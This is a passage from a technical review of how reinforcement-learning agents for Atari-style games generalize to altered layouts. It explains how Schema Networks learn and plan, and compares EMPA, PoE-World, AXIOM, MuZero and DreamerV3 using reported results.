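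Walls would be a much more demanding test because no single habit works for every wall. The agent would have to learn how the angle of each shot should depend on where the wall is. The maze results suggest that it might need to train on many thousands of layouts, and the Frogs results suggest that even an agent that did well on new walls from the same generator could fail on a wall drawn by a person. DQN's small network might also limit it on either task, since it almost completely failed to learn the varied games in Procgen. A fair experiment would also try a larger network and report the score of an agent trained on each test layout alone, so that a low score on a hard wall isn't mistaken for a failure to generalize.

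## Whether agents that model objects avoid the failure

An agent may not need varied training to cope with a raised paddle. Vicarious's Schema Network had no practice with different paddle heights either, yet it averaged 41.42 points on that test. Kansky and colleagues attribute this result to its knowledge of cause and effect. But the system also differs from A3C in its inputs, the form its rules can take and how it chooses actions. Later work on other games helps separate the effects of these differences.

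### How a Schema Network makes predictions

A Schema Network describes each frame as a list of *entities*. All entities have the same set of *attributes*, each of which is either present or absent. In the Breakout experiment, each entity was one pixel of an object, and the 53 attributes were the labels for object parts.

A *schema* is a rule that predicts one attribute, or a reward, one step ahead. It has a list of preconditions, which can include the player's action, and it applies only if all of them hold. Several schemas can predict the same attribute, and then any one of them is enough. In logical terms, AND joins the preconditions within a schema and OR joins the schemas. If precondition $i$ of schema $k$ holds with probability $p_{ki}$, the attribute will be present with probability

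$$1-\prod_k\Big(1-\prod_i p_{ki}\Big)$$

In Vicarious's deterministic Breakout, every $p_{ki}$ is 0 or 1, so the formula reduces to ordinary logic. A default rule keeps an object where it is unless a schema moves it.

The OR allows each cause of an event to have its own schema. For example, a ball may change direction because of the paddle, a wall or a brick. To make the ball turn, a planner can then look for a cause that the player can bring about.

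### A schema for the ball and paddle

Here is a simplified schema for a ball that bounces off the paddle. Let $B_t(x,y)$ mean that the ball is in column $x$ and row $y$ at time $t$, with rows counted downward, and let $P_t(x,y)$ mean the same for a pixel of the paddle. Then

$$B_{t-1}(x-1,y-1)\;\wedge\;B_t(x,y)\;\wedge\;P_t(x,y+1)\;\Rightarrow\;B_{t+1}(x+1,y-1)$$

The first two preconditions hold when the ball is moving down and to the right, and the third holds when the paddle is directly beneath it. The schema predicts that the ball will next move up and to the right. Like the Delta Schema Network of Gorodetskiy and colleagues, it uses two frames to capture the ball's direction. The real system can also have separate schemas for different parts of the paddle, which send the ball off at different angles.

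Suppose the paddle is in row 50 during training and row 46 in the test:

| | Paddle row | Ball one frame earlier | Ball at contact | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50 | (19, 48) | (20, 49) | (21, 48) |
| Raised by 4 | 46 | (19, 44) | (20, 45) | (21, 44) |

The schema contains only positions relative to the ball, not row numbers, so all three preconditions hold at the new height and the prediction is right without further training.

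The system's designers built in this independence from location rather than having the system learn it. The learning algorithm receives the attributes of each entity and of its neighbors within a fixed distance, and the 53 attributes don't include the row. It therefore can't form the rule that the ball bounces in row 49 if the paddle is in the right column, although that rule would fit the training data equally well. It does learn which neighbors and attributes matter. For example, it had to learn that the labels for different parts of a brick were irrelevant.

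Gorodetskiy and colleagues point out that applying schemas in this way is equivalent to convolution, which A3C's usual network uses only in its early layers. Vicarious thus built in the assumption that a rule learned in one row should hold in others, which reward in the standard game does not determine. The assumption is sensible and true of Breakout, so the raised paddle tests whether it is useful, not whether the system discovered it.

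Rules that apply anywhere on the screen may still not cover every situation. In the standard game, the ball meets walls above it and beside it but never below it, so training may have included no example of a ball landing on top of a wall. This can happen when a wall is in the middle of the screen. If the Schema Network lacked a rule for this, the gap did little harm, since it scored only about a point less on average with the wall than on the standard game.

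### How the system learns its schemas

For each attribute, the learning algorithm works from a table of examples. Row $x_n$ records, as zeros and ones, which attributes were present at and around an entity, and $y_n$ records whether the attribute in question was present at the next step. A candidate schema is a list $w$ with a 1 for each precondition. The product

$$(1-x_n)\cdot w$$

counts how many preconditions are missing in example $n$, and the schema applies if the count is zero. If the ball is falling and the paddle is elsewhere, for instance, the schema above has one precondition missing and predicts nothing.

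Finding the best full set of schemas is computationally intractable except in very small games, so the algorithm adds them one at a time:

1. It picks an example in which the attribute appeared but no existing schema predicted it.
2. It finds a $w$ with no preconditions missing in that example and at least one missing wherever the attribute did not appear. Among the possible choices, it prefers the one with the fewest missing across all the examples where the attribute did appear.
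3. It removes as many preconditions as it can without causing false predictions or losing correct ones.
4. It adds the schema to the set and starts again, up to a fixed limit.

The algorithm temporarily lets the entries of $w$ be fractions, which makes the second and third steps *linear programs*, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. According to Kansky and colleagues, the solutions usually consist of zeros and ones anyway.

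This procedure finds short rules that fit the data, but such rules can be wrong about causes. Gorodetskiy and colleagues found that some of their schemas tied outcomes to the player's action when the game did not, because the action and the outcome had coincided in training. Their planner needed an extra procedure to work around these false dependencies. So a system with labeled objects and explicit rules can also learn a shortcut, as the object-based Pong agent did when it followed its opponent's paddle.

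### Planning backward from a reward

To choose its actions, the Schema Network first works forward from the current frame and marks every reward that might be reachable within a fixed number of steps. Some of these rewards can't actually be reached, because the pass can combine incompatible possibilities. If the paddle could move either left or right, for example, the pass may mark a reward that would require the paddle to be in both places at once.

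The planner then works backward from the earliest of these rewards. A brick breaks only if the ball reaches it, the ball reaches it only if it leaves the paddle at a suitable angle, and the right part of the paddle meets the ball only if the player has pressed the right buttons. If no consistent chain of actions leads to the reward, the planner tries the next one. It uses the same method to avoid penalties, such as dropping the ball, and plans again after acting.

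When there is a wall in the middle of the screen, a shot that hits it doesn't lead to a brick, so the planner searches for a shot that goes around it. A3C has no comparable step. When the paddle is raised, the ball reaches it sooner, and the planner calculates the new arrival time from the schemas.

Vicarious also trained a Schema Network on small Sokoban puzzles and showed it solving larger ones, including one intended to be hard for people. The rules for pushing a block are the same on any board, so most of the added difficulty is in the planning. The company published clips of these solutions but no success rate.

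### Which advantage does the work?

The Schema Network thus had three advantages over A3C: it was given the objects, its rules applied at any location, and it planned during the test. Supplying objects is evidently not enough to prevent the failure. A3C with object labels still scored far below the Schema Network, and most object-based agents in the HackAtari tests also did badly when the gameplay changed.

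For the raised paddle, the most important advantage is probably that the rules don't depend on location. Without such rules, a model-based agent's model might predict that the ball bounces at the paddle's usual row when the paddle is in the right column. Like the fixed-row policy, this model would work perfectly in training. If the paddle then moved up by $k$ pixels, the model would predict that the ball passes through the paddle and bounces $k$ rows lower. A planner using this model could make the same mistake as A3C.

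A model-free agent could act independently of the paddle's height without any planning. Suppose its only inputs are the ball's velocity and the ball's position relative to the paddle. The agent never receives the paddle's row, so it can't respond to it, and whatever it learned about a ball ten pixels above the paddle applies at every paddle height. SCoBots performed steadily in the HackAtari tests, which suggests that relational inputs can help a policy that doesn't plan, but those tests didn't include a raised paddle.

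So being model-free probably didn't cause A3C's failure with the raised paddle. It better explains the failure with the wall. An agent can't tell from relative positions which shot will get around an obstacle, so it must either practice with such obstacles or work out the shot in advance.

Two changes to the original experiment would test this account. The first is to add the row number to the Schema Network's attributes and check whether it still handles the raised paddle. The second is to give A3C only relative positions. If the first change made the Schema Network fail and the second made A3C succeed, planning couldn't be the main reason for the difference. Neither result appears to have been published.

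### What later designers supplied by hand

Object-based agents have since played a much wider range of games. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduced EMPA, an agent that infers a game's rules and uses them to plan. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a large language model to write hundreds of short programs, each predicting one aspect of a game, and combined their predictions using learned weights. *AXIOM* (Heins and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that finds objects in pixels and learns how they move and interact.

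All of these systems had help from their designers, but of different kinds:

| System | Source of objects | Built into the rules | Help with planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Schema Network | Supplied, with a type for every pixel | Rules refer only to nearby positions | General search for rewards |
| EMPA | Supplied, with locations and contacts | A language for describing games, with 14 kinds of interaction | Rewards for subgoals and for approaching them |
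| PoE-World | Supplied by software that the team corrected for each game | A test for whether objects touch | Target objects, and distance to the target as a guide |
| AXIOM | Learned from pixels, in games with single-color objects | Simple motions and interactions with the nearest object | General search for reward and information |

In 2017 Vicarious wrote that extracting entities from Atari games "is not a hard computer vision problem", but Piriyakulkij and colleagues found the object-detection software so unreliable that they had to correct it by hand for each game. This made testing on the full Atari collection impractical.

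### New layouts, extra balls and new colors

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 simple games (27 base games and their variants) and compared it with 300 people. Each game had four to six levels with different layouts. The team measured efficiency by multiplying the share of levels won by the number of levels won per step. EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people on 79 games. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games.

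In one game, Butterflies, the player catches butterflies before they reach a set of cocoons. Double DQN won the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but failed to win the fifth within a million. Tsividis and colleagues attribute this to a slight change in the arrangement of obstacles. EMPA won all five levels within 1,000 steps. Double DQN's failure differs from A3C's because Double DQN could keep learning on the new level.

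Planning and exploration were important to EMPA's success. When the researchers removed parts of its planner or its method of exploration, EMPA failed at many more games, even though it still received objects as input and described rules in the same language. Many of these games require a key, a clear path or several steps in the right order, so they resemble Breakout with a wall more than Breakout with a raised paddle.

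However, EMPA's rules very closely matched its games. It described the games in a subset of the language the designers had used to write them, and its rules about contact applied everywhere on the board. With ten types of object, this still allowed more than $3.6\times10^{37}$ possible games, but the right kind of answer was always among them. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the match is less close.

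PoE-World's test was more like Vicarious's Juggling test. It combined three copies of Pong into a game with three balls, three opponents and one paddle for the player. The program-writing method received a demonstration of ordinary Pong lasting under a minute, but none of the new version. The table gives the agent's points minus its opponents' points.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Three-ball Pong |
|---|---|---|
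| Random play | −20.67 | −20.00 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 |
| WorldCoder with the same planner | −17.00 | −19.00 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 |

PoE-World kept about 76% of its advantage over random play, though it was a weak player to begin with. PPO had trained on ordinary Pong for 20 million steps before starting on the three-ball version. After 100,000 steps there, it showed little of its earlier skill, although it later overtook PoE-World by a wide margin. PPO's network was a type suited to lists of numbers rather than images, so PPO probably received the same objects as PoE-World. If so, its result is further evidence that objects alone don't produce transfer.

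The PoE-World agent could also train for up to 3,000 steps before its evaluation, so the comparison may not be strictly zero-shot. Piriyakulkij and colleagues then tested the agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which the player must climb ladders and avoid skulls to reach a key. PoE-World scored 100 on both the original level and a rearranged one with more enemies and ladders, while PPO scored zero on both. But PoE-World's planner reached the key in only five of nine attempts on the original level and four of nine on the rearranged one, so the scores of 100 evidently allow for several attempts.

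WorldCoder, which writes one program for the whole game, helps to isolate the value of good rules because it had the same objects and planner. It scored zero on both versions of Montezuma's Revenge. Its model wrongly allowed the player to fly around the screen, so planning with it was of little use.

The language model is another source of prior experience. It received objects with names such as "ladder", and its training presumably included a great deal of text about ladders. PoE-World's short demonstration therefore does not show how much experience is needed to learn from scratch, and neither do a person's first few minutes with a new game.

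A model-free agent can also train inside a rule-based model. When PPO practiced first in PoE-World's simulated game, it needed about 200,000 steps in the real game to beat random play, compared with a million without that practice. In principle, the same method could supply the variation that standard Breakout lacks. A model with location-independent rules could simulate the paddle at many heights, and the agent could practice at those heights before encountering them in the real game.

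### Learning that location doesn't matter

AXIOM comes closest to learning, rather than being given, rules that apply regardless of location. Its rules for interactions include an object's absolute position as well as its distance from the nearest object. At first, one event can produce a narrow rule for one place. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging similar rules and keeps a merged rule if it improves a measure of how well the model predicts rewards and motion. A merged rule can cover places between and around the original ones.

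Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten simple games, with and without merging. Without merging, its total reward over 10,000 steps fell from 206 to 48 in Hunt and from 190 to 45 in Gold. They describe merging as crucial for games that require spatial generalization. In some other games, merging made little difference or hurt performance, partly because early merging discouraged exploration.

These results suggest that an agent can learn to ignore location if it has seen similar events in different places. In standard Breakout, however, every bounce off the paddle would occur at the same height, so merging would produce a rule that covers many columns but only one row. AXIOM might then fail to predict the first bounce off a raised paddle, although it could add a new rule once it had seen one. Heins and colleagues didn't test this kind of change.

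The AXIOM researchers changed the objects' colors or shapes halfway through training. New shapes did little harm in Explode, the game whose results they plotted. New colors made AXIOM treat familiar objects as new types and relearn how they behaved, so reward dropped slightly before recovering. When the researchers told the system that colors might change, it could identify the objects by shape and keep using the rules it had already learned. An agent that has to find objects for itself can therefore still depend on those objects looking the same.

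AXIOM had a substantial advantage in learning speed, but not in every game. It collected more reward than both BBF, a model-free agent, and DreamerV3, a model-based one, in six of the ten games. In Cross and Drive it did worse than both on average, contrary to the paper's statement that it matched or beat them in every game. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's assumptions about objects, and they leave harder games such as Atari's to future work.

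### World models without built-in objects

If prediction and planning prevent the failure, they should help even when the agent isn't given objects. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested this with MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns to predict rewards, values and actions and plans with those predictions. They trained it on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested it on new levels. For comparison, they built a model-free agent with the same network and as many other shared features as possible.

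| Agent | Average score on new levels (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Model-free (Q-learning) | 0.36 |
| Same agent, also learning a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also learning to reconstruct images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also learning to recognize which frames follow | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also learning to predict its own future representations | 0.64 |

The agent in the second row learned a model but didn't plan with it, and this accounted for 0.09 of MuZero's 0.14-point lead over the model-free agent. Using the model to choose actions and improve the policy added the other 0.05. The extra prediction tasks raised the score by up to another 0.14. In these games, learning to predict helped more by improving the network's representations than by allowing it to plan.

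But these benefits depended on varied training. The extra prediction tasks barely improved MuZero's performance on new levels when it trained on only ten levels, but they helped substantially when it trained on 100 or more. Standard Breakout has a single layout, so it is closer to the ten-level case.

Anand and colleagues also tested MuZero on robot-arm tasks it had never trained on, which had new goals instead of new layouts. After training on ten tasks, it succeeded on 97.6% of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5% of attempts at new ones, compared with 6.8% for the model-free agent on the new tasks. Also training it to reconstruct images didn't help here. One reason they suggest is that the model's training data was biased toward the tasks it had practiced, so its predictions may have been poor elsewhere. An agent also has to find out what the new goal is, and it can't learn that from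 an accurate model of how objects move.

Learned models can also make predictions that violate basic physics. Piriyakulkij and colleagues cite Diamond, a neural network that generates future game frames. Even after training on almost 100 hours of data, it sometimes predicted that a player would walk through a wall or teleport. An agent that planned with those predictions could choose moves that the real game doesn't allow.

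Other model-based agents don't plan during the test. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences that the model predicts. After training, the policy chooses each action directly, as A3C's does. If the world model never produced a raised paddle, the policy would have had no practice with one, so we can infer little about how DreamerV3 would cope from the fact that it is model-based.

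*VIGOR* (2026) reports that DreamerV3's performance on simulated control tasks dropped sharply after large changes to the camera position, the background or the color of the light. DreamerV3's average zero-shot score across all the visual changes was 635.3. A method that uses the same kind of world model, but encourages the agent's internal representations to stay consistent when the image changes, scored 767.8.

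*Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) tested how Dreamer agents handle changes in how objects move. In one task, CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the researchers vary the pole's length. Agents coped better when the world model received the value of the changed quantity as an extra input. The equivalent in Breakout would be to give the agent the paddle's height, which would help only if the height varied in training.
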